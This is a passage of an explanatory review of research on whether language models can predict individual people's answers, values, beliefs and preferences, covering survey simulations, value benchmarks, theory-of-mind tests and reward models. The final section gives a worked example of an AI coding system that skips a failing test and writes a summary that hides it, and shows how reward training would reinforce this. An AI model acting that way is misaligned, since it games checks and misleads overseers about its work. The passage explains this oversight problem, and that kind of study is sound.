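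The models' accuracy also depended on the topic. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about which policies people supported, the simulations recovered question-specific signal worth 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered only 0.4%, although about half of the variance in these answers was stable and specific to the question. Similarly, in the election survey, GPT-3 explained 21% of the differences in how liberal or conservative people were, but only 0.05% of the differences in patriotism.

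This is probably because political opinions are correlated. If someone supports a higher minimum wage, a model trained on a lot of political argument can guess her view on taxing the rich. Her past survey answers are much less useful for predicting how she will respond to an unusual experiment on consumer choice, even if she would respond fairly consistently each time.

### Training that helps and training that hurts

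Training on more human answers made this problem worse in two models that Ahn and colleagues examined, both of which other researchers had trained on answers from Twin-2K-500 participants. In Peng's studies, the question-specific signal that GPT-4.1 recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in deviations. In Twin-2K-500, the figure for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 5.7% to 0.5%. Training did increase the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the added variation did not match how particular people differed.

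Park and colleagues found the opposite. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers, which raised its accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0% to 75.2%, above that of Claude Opus 5.5. But they trained it on answers to the same questions that it later had to predict for new people, so it could learn, for instance, how religious upbringing relates to the answers to a specific question about abortion.

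Little of this may carry over to new experiments. One version of the model trained on 170 experiments explained 7.6% of individual deviations in the experiments used for training, but only 0.7% in the 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without that training, explained 1.8% in the new ones. Training on human answers seems to work well for a pollster who asks the same questions every year, but is much less promising for a system that has to predict how its user will react to something new.

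### How "85% of human consistency" and "a tenth of the signal" can both be true

The Twin-2K-500 simulations received both kinds of verdict. On Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the original scoring, which gives credit for near misses, people matched their own earlier answers 81.6% of the time. The simulations scored 72.7%, or 89% of that. The item mean, which is the average answer to each question and contains no information about individuals, scored 75.6%, or 93% of human consistency. The simulations' score therefore doesn't show that they captured most of each person.

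Always guessing the most popular answer to Park's survey questions already achieves 75% of human consistency, so only the last 25 percentage points measure knowledge of the person. The simulations based on interviews reached 87%, about half of the way from 75% to 100%, and the simulations based on both interviews and survey answers got two thirds of the way.

On the personality questionnaire in the same study, the simulations based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's trait scores, but their average error was exactly as large as if they had predicted the average person's scores every time. When several traits are pooled, a simulation can get a high correlation by predicting patterns that most people share, such as rating themselves as more agreeable than neurotic.

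Two thirds of the distance is still far more than a tenth, and the use of different measures explains only part of the difference. Ahn and colleagues report shares of variance, which look smaller than correlations. But the German panel's correlation of 0.59 corresponds to roughly 35% of the variance, well above any result in their four datasets.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how closely the information relates to the questions. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and work, which people also talk about when they tell their life stories. The German simulations also drew on the broad survey that supplied the test questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, varied the information used to simulate people's answers to a personality questionnaire. The parts of a person's survey history most relevant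 to personality worked nearly as well as the whole history, while demographics alone did worse. The choice of model seems to matter less. Given the same interviews and survey answers, Qwen3.5-27B without extra training reached 69.0% on Park's questions, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

So a simulation of the friend might predict her behaviour well if she had spent part of the interview talking about her father. If she had talked only about politics and her taste in films, it would probably predict that she would do what most people do.

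### Whether newer models do better

Most of Ahn's results come from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which newer models outperform at most tasks. Ahn and colleagues also scored predictions on Peng's studies from other models that had the full survey history. GPT-5 explained 2.2% of individual deviations, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.1% and DeepSeek 3.4%. GPT-4.1 explained 3.1% at its default settings, and reached 4.4% only when the researchers turned off the randomness in its answers. The newer models were no better at this, although some were much better at mathematics and programming.

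Centaur did worst, at 0.2%, though it received only a short psychological summary of each person. Llama, the model family it comes from, scored the same with that summary. Centaur wasn't built for this test, but its training on ten million choices evidently didn't enable it to use a description to distinguish one person from another.

Zhang and Ma tested several open models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, on Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and two older DeepSeek models were the most accurate. Most correlations for single questions were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce.

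The most encouraging evidence for newer models comes from Park and colleagues. An earlier version of their study reported 83% of human consistency from the interview alone and 86% from the interview and survey answers together. With Claude Opus 5.5, these figures are 87% and 92%, which is a real improvement if both versions scored the same questions in the same way. But Claude Opus 5.5 still did no better than the average on the money games, so a stronger model doesn't automatically fix the problem there.

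Newer models may fail to predict people's mistakes. In a vaccine scenario that Zhang and Ma used, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm from doing nothing than cause harm by acting, but five of the models simulated refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4%. When asked how many African countries there are, after a prompt that mentioned a number meant to bias the answer, three of the models nearly always gave the correct figure of 54. To predict the answer of someone who doesn't know that figure, a model has to disregard it. Models may also weigh options differently from people when choosing for themselves, as *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found with price and quality.

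### Setting models beside spouses and relatives

These results don't show that language models predict individuals worse than people do. Couples guessing each other's tastes and relatives guessing patients' wishes also struggled to beat predictions based on what most people want. Applying Ahn's split to spouses' guesses might show that they recover a small share of the signal too.

Ahn and colleagues compare simulations with averages, a regression and people's own earlier answers, and Park and colleagues use similar benchmarks. Neither study includes people's predictions of other people, so the results don't show whether a model can predict someone as well as a good friend can. To find out, researchers would need people and models to make predictions about the same individuals.

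A useful experiment would include two groups of human predictors. Strangers would read the same interview transcript as the model, so any difference between their predictions and the model's would come from what each inferred from it. Spouses would rely on what they already know, which would show how much of a person a two-hour interview leaves out. The experimenters should give everyone, including the model, the average answer to each question. Otherwise a spouse could predict less accurately than the model only because they don't know what most Americans think about trade policy.

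Treatment decisions would be a good place to try this, because a patient who can no longer speak needs somebody to predict her wishes. A language model could use her medical records, old letters, or an interview she gave while she was well.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) examined a related problem, whether four models changed their treatment recommendations when told what a patient valued. All four acknowledged the patient's values every time. They also all changed their recommendations, but by different amounts and not always in the same direction. Their starting recommendations differed too. In a heart case, GPT-5.2's scored 4 for aggressiveness and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scored 2. The test used only two cases, and the models didn't have to work out what the patient wanted.

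## Whether language models infer the values behind choices

In the treatment test, the researchers told the models what the patient valued. Usually a model has to infer a person's values from what they have chosen or said before, and it can often predict their next choice without inferring those values.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare assistant whose user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment options, even if she has to wait longer for an appointment. These doctors all happen to be family doctors. The assistant might infer that she wants to understand her treatment and decide for herself, or it might infer only that she likes family doctors. Both inferences lead to the same predictions until she has to choose between a heart specialist who explains everything and a family doctor who rushes her.

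More choices of the same kind don't help tell the two explanations apart, because both fit every such choice equally well. An observer who is 70% sure at first that she just likes family doctors will still be 70% sure after 40 appointments.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze and colleagues turned this problem into a test. They used 11 values, such as not harming others, justice and tradition, and 20 pairs of superficial features, such as addressing the user formally or informally. A model first reads 5, 20 or 40 of one user's choices between two AI tools. For example, the user might always pick a tool that avoids harm and is formal over one that is fair and informal. The model then predicts which tool the user will pick when the one that avoids harm is informal and the fair one is formal.

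The deep value generalization rate is the share of these test choices in which the model predicts that the user will pick the option with the value she has favoured so far. A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the superficial feature scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The nine models averaged 0.30, so they followed the feature about 70% of the time, and all nine scored significantly below 0.5.

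Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In three of five pairs from the same family, the smaller model had the higher rate, though the differences were small. The number of examples made almost no difference, which is expected if the examples can't separate the two explanations. The rate depended more on which value was favoured. It was 0.51 for tradition, 0.42 for universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), and lowest for keeping promises and self-improvement.

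### What a score below chance means

The user may really care how formally a tool addresses her, and nothing in the examples rules this out, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the models were wrong. The rate therefore measures which explanation a model favours to begin with.

People do rule out some explanations for a choice without any evidence from the person who made it. In an example from *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, and we assume she wanted small classes, not the university that comes first in the alphabet. But hardly anyone chooses a university by the alphabet, while plenty of people prefer formality. A person who read the benchmark's examples might well follow the formal style too, especially since it is easier to spot than a value buried in the description of a contract-checking tool.

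Ashkinaze and colleagues ran three experiments with people, but only to check their materials. In one, they told participants which value a user preferred, and the participants predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. This shows that people can recognise the values in the options and find it reasonable that a value would guide such choices. But the participants didn't have to infer the value from examples, as the models did, so we can't say whether the models' 0.30 is worse than people would score on the same task.

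When the researchers told the models to generalize from the deeper value, the rate rose only to 0.33, even though this instruction removed the ambiguity about what to do. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without that instruction lowered the rate to 0.25, and the written reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options stood for, so they seem to have more difficulty working out the value from the examples than applying it.

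The test is also a worst case, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge, because the value and the feature always go together in the examples, whereas in real life they sometimes don't. Suppose the observer of the patient expects each explanation to predict her choices correctly 90% of the time. If she goes to the heart specialist once, his confidence that she just likes family doctors falls from 70% to 21%. The benchmark doesn't test whether models can use such evidence. The nine models, which include GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are all old, and none was built to reason at length before answering.

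### Predicting answers from a person's other answers

Survey data contain plenty of such evidence, since people combine opinions in many different ways. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) uses the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about topics such as religion, family, trust and politics. The paper's dataset, IndieValueCatalog, turns about 93,000 people's answers to 253 questions into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model reads between 50 and 200 of one person's statements, then picks the statement it predicts that person would agree with on each of 39 other questions. The test covered 800 people, with three different sets of 39 questions for each person.

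The tested models got between 55% and 65% right. The table shows results for GPT-4o and several other methods, both when the answers recorded only agreement or disagreement and when they kept finer grades, such as "somewhat satisfied" and "very satisfied".

| Predictor | Coarse answers | Finer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
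| GPT-4o, told her demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of her statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the people most like her | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on other people's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

The statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy on coarse answers by almost nine percentage points. But even with 200 of them, it did slightly worse than always giving the world's most common answer. Simulations of people that are scored on survey answers have the same weakness.

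The trained model does much better, but its score alone doesn't justify Jiang and colleagues calling it a value reasoner. The method in the row above finds the people who share the most statements with her and copies the majority's answer. It contains nothing about why anyone holds these views, yet it scores within about a point of the trained model. Both methods relied on other people's answers to the test questions, so their scores don't help resolve the value generalization problem.

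Before any training on the survey, Llama 3.1 8B was best at predicting the answers of people from Oceania, who in this dataset all come from New Zealand. Their answers cluster more tightly around a few options than those of people on other continents, so a model can score well on them from a rough estimate of New Zealanders' opinions.

### Writing the values down

If a model puts someone's values into words, researchers can read the description and test whether it predicts anything. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. Gemma 2 9B then saw only the profile and predicted the person's remaining ratings. The researchers trained Gemma on half of the raters and tested it on the other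 half. The ratings covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic conversations, moral judgements and preferences between chatbot answers.

To measure how informative a profile is, they compared predictions made from it with those of a model given data on how people in general rate each item but nothing about this rater. They calculated the average increase in the logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual answer. Suppose that probability is 50% without any information about her, 60% with her profile and 65% with the original examples of her ratings. The profile then adds ln 0.60 − ln 0.50 = 0.18 and the examples add ln 0.65 − ln 0.50 = 0.26, so the profile keeps about 70% of the information in the examples.

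In the four large datasets, the real profiles kept more than 70% of what the examples reveal. This is information about individuals, because the comparison already accounts for how people in general rate each item. The profiles also predicted better than demographics everywhere except on political opinions, where the demographics included people's political leanings. But the examples themselves may not reveal much, as the invented numbers show.

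Profiles often didn't need to be specific to one person. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into two groups and gave each group a shared profile, they kept 60% of the information about toxicity ratings and 51% of the information about political opinions. Eight shared profiles worked about as well as a separate profile for everyone. Using only two worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, where people's differences may be harder to sort into a few types.

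A profile does not necessarily describe values. The profile for one toxicity group includes "High tolerance for offensive language", which summarises how its members rate things without explaining why. One member may value free speech, while another may be used to swearing after years of working in a kitchen. Sorensen and colleagues point out that several values could explain the same ratings, and that the model writing the profile may pick one arbitrarily.

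The wording of a profile affects the predictions in sensible ways. The researchers took pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions for the same question, and asked another model to match each profile to its prediction. For example, when the question was whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, a profile stressing individual liberty led to a 92% probability of "moral", and one that put the collective good first led to a 94% probability of "immoral". The model matched profiles to predictions correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. These were the easiest cases, because the researchers had picked the profiles that differed most in their effects. Still, the result suggests that if the assistant's profile of the patient read "wants to understand her treatment", the assistant would probably favour the heart specialist. It doesn't show whether the model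 would have written that profile or "likes family doctors".

### Letting people correct the inferences

The patient could settle this herself if the assistant showed her what it had inferred. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried something similar. They had a language model suggest reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condense those reasons into ten named dimensions. These included privacy and respect for tradition for moral dilemmas, and emotional depth and humour for films. The researchers then located each dimension within the 4,096 numbers that a language model uses to represent an option, so they could estimate ten preferences for each person instead of thousands.

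About 450 people took part for each topic, and each made 20 choices. One group only made choices. After every choice, the others also saw three statements of what the system would infer from it. Some could accept or remove each statement, and the rest could change it on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". To measure accuracy, the researchers predicted each choice from the same person's other choices.

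| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions, compared with ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Accepting or removing inferences, compared with no feedback | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adjusting inferences on a scale, compared with no feedback | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Correction improved prediction by a few percentage points in three of the four cases. The change of −0.7 in the fourth is too small to distinguish from no effect. The benefit was largest when the system had seen only a few choices, and it shrank as the system saw more. Corrections would therefore be useful to a new user's assistant, which has little other information about the user.

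The named dimensions helped more than the corrections did, but perhaps not because they capture people's reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues also used a standard statistical method to find the ten dimensions along which the options vary most. These unnamed dimensions have no connection to anyone's reasons, yet they predicted film choices about as well as the named ones, and did somewhat worse on moral dilemmas.

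People also aren't reliable judges of whether such a system has understood them. Those who accepted or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback, even though the feedback hadn't made the predictions more accurate. They may have preferred it because it described them as they like to see themselves. Or it may have described their tastes correctly, and the 20 choices between films may have been a poor test of it.

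### Knowing what someone believes

A forward model needs a person's beliefs as well as her values, and researchers have tested language models on beliefs for longer than on values. The classic test is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, then Anne moves it to a box, and the person being tested is asked where Sally will look for it. Someone who keeps track of what Sally believes will say the basket, even though the marble is now in the box.

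A right answer shows that the model can separate what a character believes from what is true, at least in stories like this. But the story is so well known that a model might have learned the answer from its training text. If the box and the basket were made of glass, Sally would see the marble in the box when she came back, but a model that had only learned the pattern would still say the basket. Cuzzolin (2026) reviews this research in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, citing a 2023 study by Ullman in which models failed after trivial changes to such tasks, and finds that most researchers remain sceptical.

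Newer models do much better on false-belief tasks. In an experiment reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the place where the character believed the object was, and 0% to its real location. GPT-4o's answers were erratic. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a study of planning actions to give someone a particular belief, compared models with people on false-belief tasks. GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same as people, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower than people.

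### From a belief to an action

To predict what someone will do, a model also has to use the belief it has identified. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them right.

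| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The models nearly always recognised that Mary couldn't know about the mould, but they often predicted that she would report it anyway. GPT-4o's 15.3% is far below chance because it usually judged people as if they had known what the reader knows. This resembles projection, except that the model attributes its own knowledge, rather than its own tastes, to the other person. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Reasoning step by step didn't help, because the model still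 assumed that the neighbour might know about the snake.

The stories aren't hard for people. Gu and colleagues kept only those for which all three of their human checkers agreed on what the character would do with and without the information. The stories also don't require knowing anything about an individual, since practically nobody wants mouldy chips. A model that fails here may have the right belief and the right value but not combine them, a step the forward model requires.

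Reminding the models of their own answers about what the character knew raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at predicting actions from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. Accuracy at judging whether the action was reasonable rose to 84.1% for Claude, but only to 42.2% for GPT-4o.

The results for newer models are mixed. GPT-5 answers questions about what characters know almost perfectly, but it predicts their actions less accurately than o1-preview, a model from 2024. *DialToM* (2026) reports that leading models show a similar gap on RecToM, another recent benchmark. GPT-5's successors may well have closed the gap, especially on the stories used to test GPT-5, which have been public for two years.

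Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether help could narrow the gap between how well three small open models infer what people know and how well they predict what people will do. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama 3.1 8B was right about what characters knew 99.4% of the time, but about what they would do only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the second score to 63.2%, and a little extra training on an answered question from the same set of stories raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model answered questions, with no extra training, raised it to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on whether the action was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model had learned to reason from people's beliefs in general, both scores should have risen. On another benchmark, which follows how characters' mental states change over time, Llama scored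 only 32.6% with the most effective help.

A reminder works on the Pringles story because the model already has the right belief and only needs to use it. In the Deep Value Benchmark, the models could use a value once they were told it, but rarely inferred it from the examples. An assistant that has watched the patient choose her doctors could fail in either way. It might never work out that she wants things explained to her, or it might know this and still book the family doctor who hurries her out.

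## Reward models as predictors of human evaluators

The assistant in that example could at least study one patient's choices over time. A reward model predicts what evaluators will prefer, and it usually learns from the combined choices of many evaluators, often with only a few from each. Developers then rely on its scores for far more outputs than any evaluator will read, so it matters what the scores predict.

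### From comparisons to a score

Suppose the friend asks an AI system whether to take the job, and the system writes two replies. Reply A compares the salary with the cost of moving in detail. Reply B covers the money more briefly and asks how often she would be able to see her parents. Evaluators read both replies, and each picks one. From many such choices, a developer trains a network to give every reply a score, r, that fits the Bradley–Terry formula:

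P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the exponential rule for two options, with β set to 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

During training, the developer adjusts the network to minimise the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gives to the choice an evaluator actually made. If 70% of evaluators prefer A, this average is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.61 when A's score is 0.85 higher, and 0.77 when it is 2.2 higher. The average is lowest when A's score is higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, because the formula then gives A a 70% chance, which matches the share of evaluators who prefer it.

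Another million evaluators would make the estimate of 0.85 more precise, but anyone using it to predict individuals would still guess A every time and be right for 70% of them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) that this amounts to assuming a single user who holds the average opinion. In their example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of people always unhappy, while giving each answer as often as people prefer it leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

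The score doesn't record who the evaluators were, what they believed or why they chose as they did, and very different groups can produce the same 0.85. Every evaluator might waver, picking A on seven days out of ten, and then nobody could predict their choices correctly more than 70% of the time. Or 70% might always want the figures and 30% always want the question about the parents, so someone who knew the evaluators could predict every choice. Or reply A might contain a wrong tax rate that 70% of the evaluators missed, all of whom would have picked B if they had noticed it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the formula can hold even when evaluators' choices are completely fixed, as long as their personal biases follow a particular statistical distribution.

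### What the score does with disagreement

With more than two replies, the score can rank two of them in the opposite order from the majority. Suppose a third reply, C, only tells the friend to follow her heart. In a new group of evaluators, 60% rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
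|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, the fitted scores rank B first and give it a 58% chance of beating A, although 60% of the evaluators prefer A. Winning every comparison with C raises B's score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when evaluators differ in ways the data don't record, fitting the formula ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons they win. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that training a reward model implicitly aggregates votes, even though developers usually describe the training as estimating how good each output is.

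Recovering the separate groups from the votes is hard. Suppose half the evaluators rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The votes on every pair then split 50–50, as they would if half ranked the replies B, A, C and half C, A, B. If each evaluator judges only one pair, a developer can't tell these two populations apart, but a full ranking from each person would show the difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a general result that choices between two outputs don't identify the hidden types of evaluator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary.

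Researchers can still look for signs that one ranking isn't enough. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted a version of the formula that allows several rankings, each with its own weight. They applied it mainly to language models' choices but also to people's answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Fitting the human answers took the equivalent of about 2.6 equally weighted rankings. Because the method assigns a ranking to each comparison rather than to each person, it doesn't show which people hold which view.

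Real reward models also depart from the ideal fit in the 70% example. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar differences in score for pairs on which evaluators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when the models were trained on every evaluator's individual choice. A large difference in score is therefore weak evidence that people agree.

### How often reward models are right

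*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on comparisons in which people had voted between chatbot replies, leaving out ties.

| Type of question | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Guessing would get half of these right. Both models did best on mathematics, probably because evaluators there tend to prefer the correct answer. The samples are small, and leaving out ties removes the pairs people found hardest to choose between.

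Public reward models have done similarly on other data. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested a model from the Skywork family on two collections of human comparisons. The model picked the preferred reply 64% of the time on one collection and 59% on the other. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' rankings of a wide range of things with rankings made by visitors to the website EloEverything. The average Kendall's τ was 0.29, which means that a model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The models also differed considerably from one another. Perfect agreement with the visitors was unlikely because they saw pictures and could answer by personal taste.

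Judging these figures requires knowing how often people agree with each other, and "human agreement" can mean several things. If 70% of evaluators prefer A, two evaluators chosen at random agree 58% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for projection. A reward model that always favours A agrees with 70% of individual evaluators and with the majority 100% of the time.

*TASTE* (2026) had panels of five raters choose between AI-generated graphic designs, and on average 74.1% of raters sided with their panel's majority. *UrbanAlign* (2026) randomly split the people who had voted on each pair of street photographs into two groups, and the groups' majorities matched 83.5% of the time. A vision-language model's choices matched people's 72.4% of the time. It about equalled the human figure on which street looks safer (81.8% against 81.6%), but fell far short on which looks more depressing (68.5%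 against 86.7%). Neither study involved chat replies, where people may agree more or less often. Still, the results suggest that a reward model with 74% accuracy may be closer to the limit set by human disagreement than that figure implies.

An accuracy far above such a limit usually points to a mistake in the test. *TASTE* treats anything over 78% on its own data as suspect. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), Kirin withdrew an earlier claim that a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity had picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time. The test had always presented the preferred reply first, and in about three quarters of pairs the classifier favoured whichever reply came first. Scored in both orders, it was right 64.7% of the time. Eldagla and colleagues found a similar problem in the published code for LoRe, a 2025 method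 of building reward models for individuals. The code formatted rejected replies with stray brackets and quotation marks, so a network could identify them without learning anyone's preferences. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

Language models used as judges have the same limits as dedicated reward models. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested how well both predict people's ratings of personalised replies. The reward models, trained from small language models, reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3, similar to that of stronger judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Trained human annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The paper suggests that, ideally, the user a reply was written for should judge it.

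### Reward models for individuals

If evaluators differ in stable ways, a reward model could predict their choices better by taking into account who is choosing. Barreto and colleagues propose learning a set of features of replies and describing each person by the weight they give each one. For example, a network might find two features that we could call financial detail and attention to family, though the features needn't have names. Reply A has 2 units of the first and none of the second, and reply B has 1 unit of each. Someone with weights of 1 and 0.15 scores A at 2 and B at 1.15, the same 0.85 difference as before. The friend, with weights of 1 and 2, scores A at 2 and B at 3, so the formula gives a 73% chance that she prefers B. For a new user, the features stay the same and only the weights have to be estimated, which should take just a few comparisons.

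Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on new people. Adding raters can bring this limit down to zero, but collecting more comparisons from the same raters can't. For a given number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater. However, to learn which tastes go together, a developer needs several choices from the same person. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments with language models, individual weights helped more when there were more raters and when the raters disagreed more.

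Few existing datasets include both many people and many comparisons from each. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes another method of adapting reward models to users, uses two datasets. PRISM includes 1,287 people, with an average of six conversations each. The other, a collection of Reddit summaries, includes only 40 people but has about 3,750 comparisons from each.

Differences between evaluators can also stay hidden when the replies they compare are too similar. If both replies to the friend discuss only money, evaluators who care about family cannot show that in their choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that the replies in standard comparisons are too alike to reveal the diversity of people's preferences. The researchers therefore prompted models to produce contrasting replies and collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries, in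 a dataset called Community Alignment.

Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM and Community Alignment to test whether individual weights improve predictions. They split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, then measured accuracy with and without the personal part. On Community Alignment, where the typical user had supplied 225 comparisons, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Restricting the test to users with at least 250 comparisons did not change this result. For new users with only five comparisons, fitting personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The shared part alone raised accuracy from 64% to about 67%, and it worked just as well for people whose choices the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

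This result may just mean that the method is bad at finding individual preferences, so the researchers also tested it on preferences they had planted. For invented users with opposing tastes, a single shared set of weights predicted 52% of choices, while individual weights predicted 91%. When they added a strong artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method can therefore find strong individual preferences like these, but it might miss weaker ones or ones that the underlying Skywork model doesn't represent well. The researchers also used only English-language comparisons from Community Alignment, which may have removed some of the differences between countries.

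*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that training on averaged preferences serves a hypothetical average user who matches no real person well. The shared weights are wrong about a third of the time, but Eldagla's results show that it is hard to do better for any particular person. This may have more to do with the comparisons than with the people. Value profiles, the short written descriptions that Sorensen and colleagues tested, contained information about how individuals differ on political opinions and hate speech, but a choice between two competent chatbot replies may depend less on such differences.

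*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of replies designed to differ in ways that matter to a particular user. The researchers took questions from real users, together with a list of what each user wanted the answer to cover, and had Gemini 3 Flash write one reply that followed the list and another that avoided it. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate at picking the reply that followed the list, with a score of 72% to 76%, depending on the topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74%, and GPT-5.1 65% to 71%. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%.

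In the main test, the standard reward models and the judges received no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute the success of both to an overlap between what individual users want and what most people want. Differences in general quality may also have helped, because human checkers rated both replies highly but gave the wrong ones somewhat lower marks for helpfulness (for example, 4.30 out of 5 against 4.97 for questions about society and culture). The users never chose between the replies, so the benchmark measures whether a model can find the reply that fits a user's stated wishes, which may not always be the one the user would pick.

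### Evaluators who can't see what happened

Individual weights don't help when an evaluator is mistaken about what she is judging. Suppose a system writes software for an evaluator who wants a new feature and wants the system to run every test. She values a working feature at +3 and a skipped test at −5. She reads the system's summary of each attempt, which doesn't mention skipped tests.

| What the system did | What she believes it did | Worth by her values | Worth as she sees it |
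|---|---|---|---|
| Built the feature and ran every test | The same | +3 | +3 |
| Built the feature but skipped a failing test | Built the feature and ran every test | −2 | +3 |
| Ran every test and reported that it couldn't build the feature | The same | 0 | 0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she prefers the second attempt to the third 95% of the time, although the second is worse by her own values. A reward model trained on the system's full record would associate her approval with what the system actually did and learn that skipping a test does not reduce her approval. Training the system with that reward model would encourage it to skip more tests.

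Leon Lang and Patrick Forré propose a remedy in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). If developers knew what an evaluator believed the system had done, they could attach her feedback to that behaviour instead of to what the system actually did. In their model, one list of numbers describes how strongly each feature is present in what the system did, and another describes how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. Her values give each feature a weight. The true worth of an attempt is found by multiplying each number in the first list by its feature's weight and adding the results. Her feedback depends on the same calculation applied to the second list.

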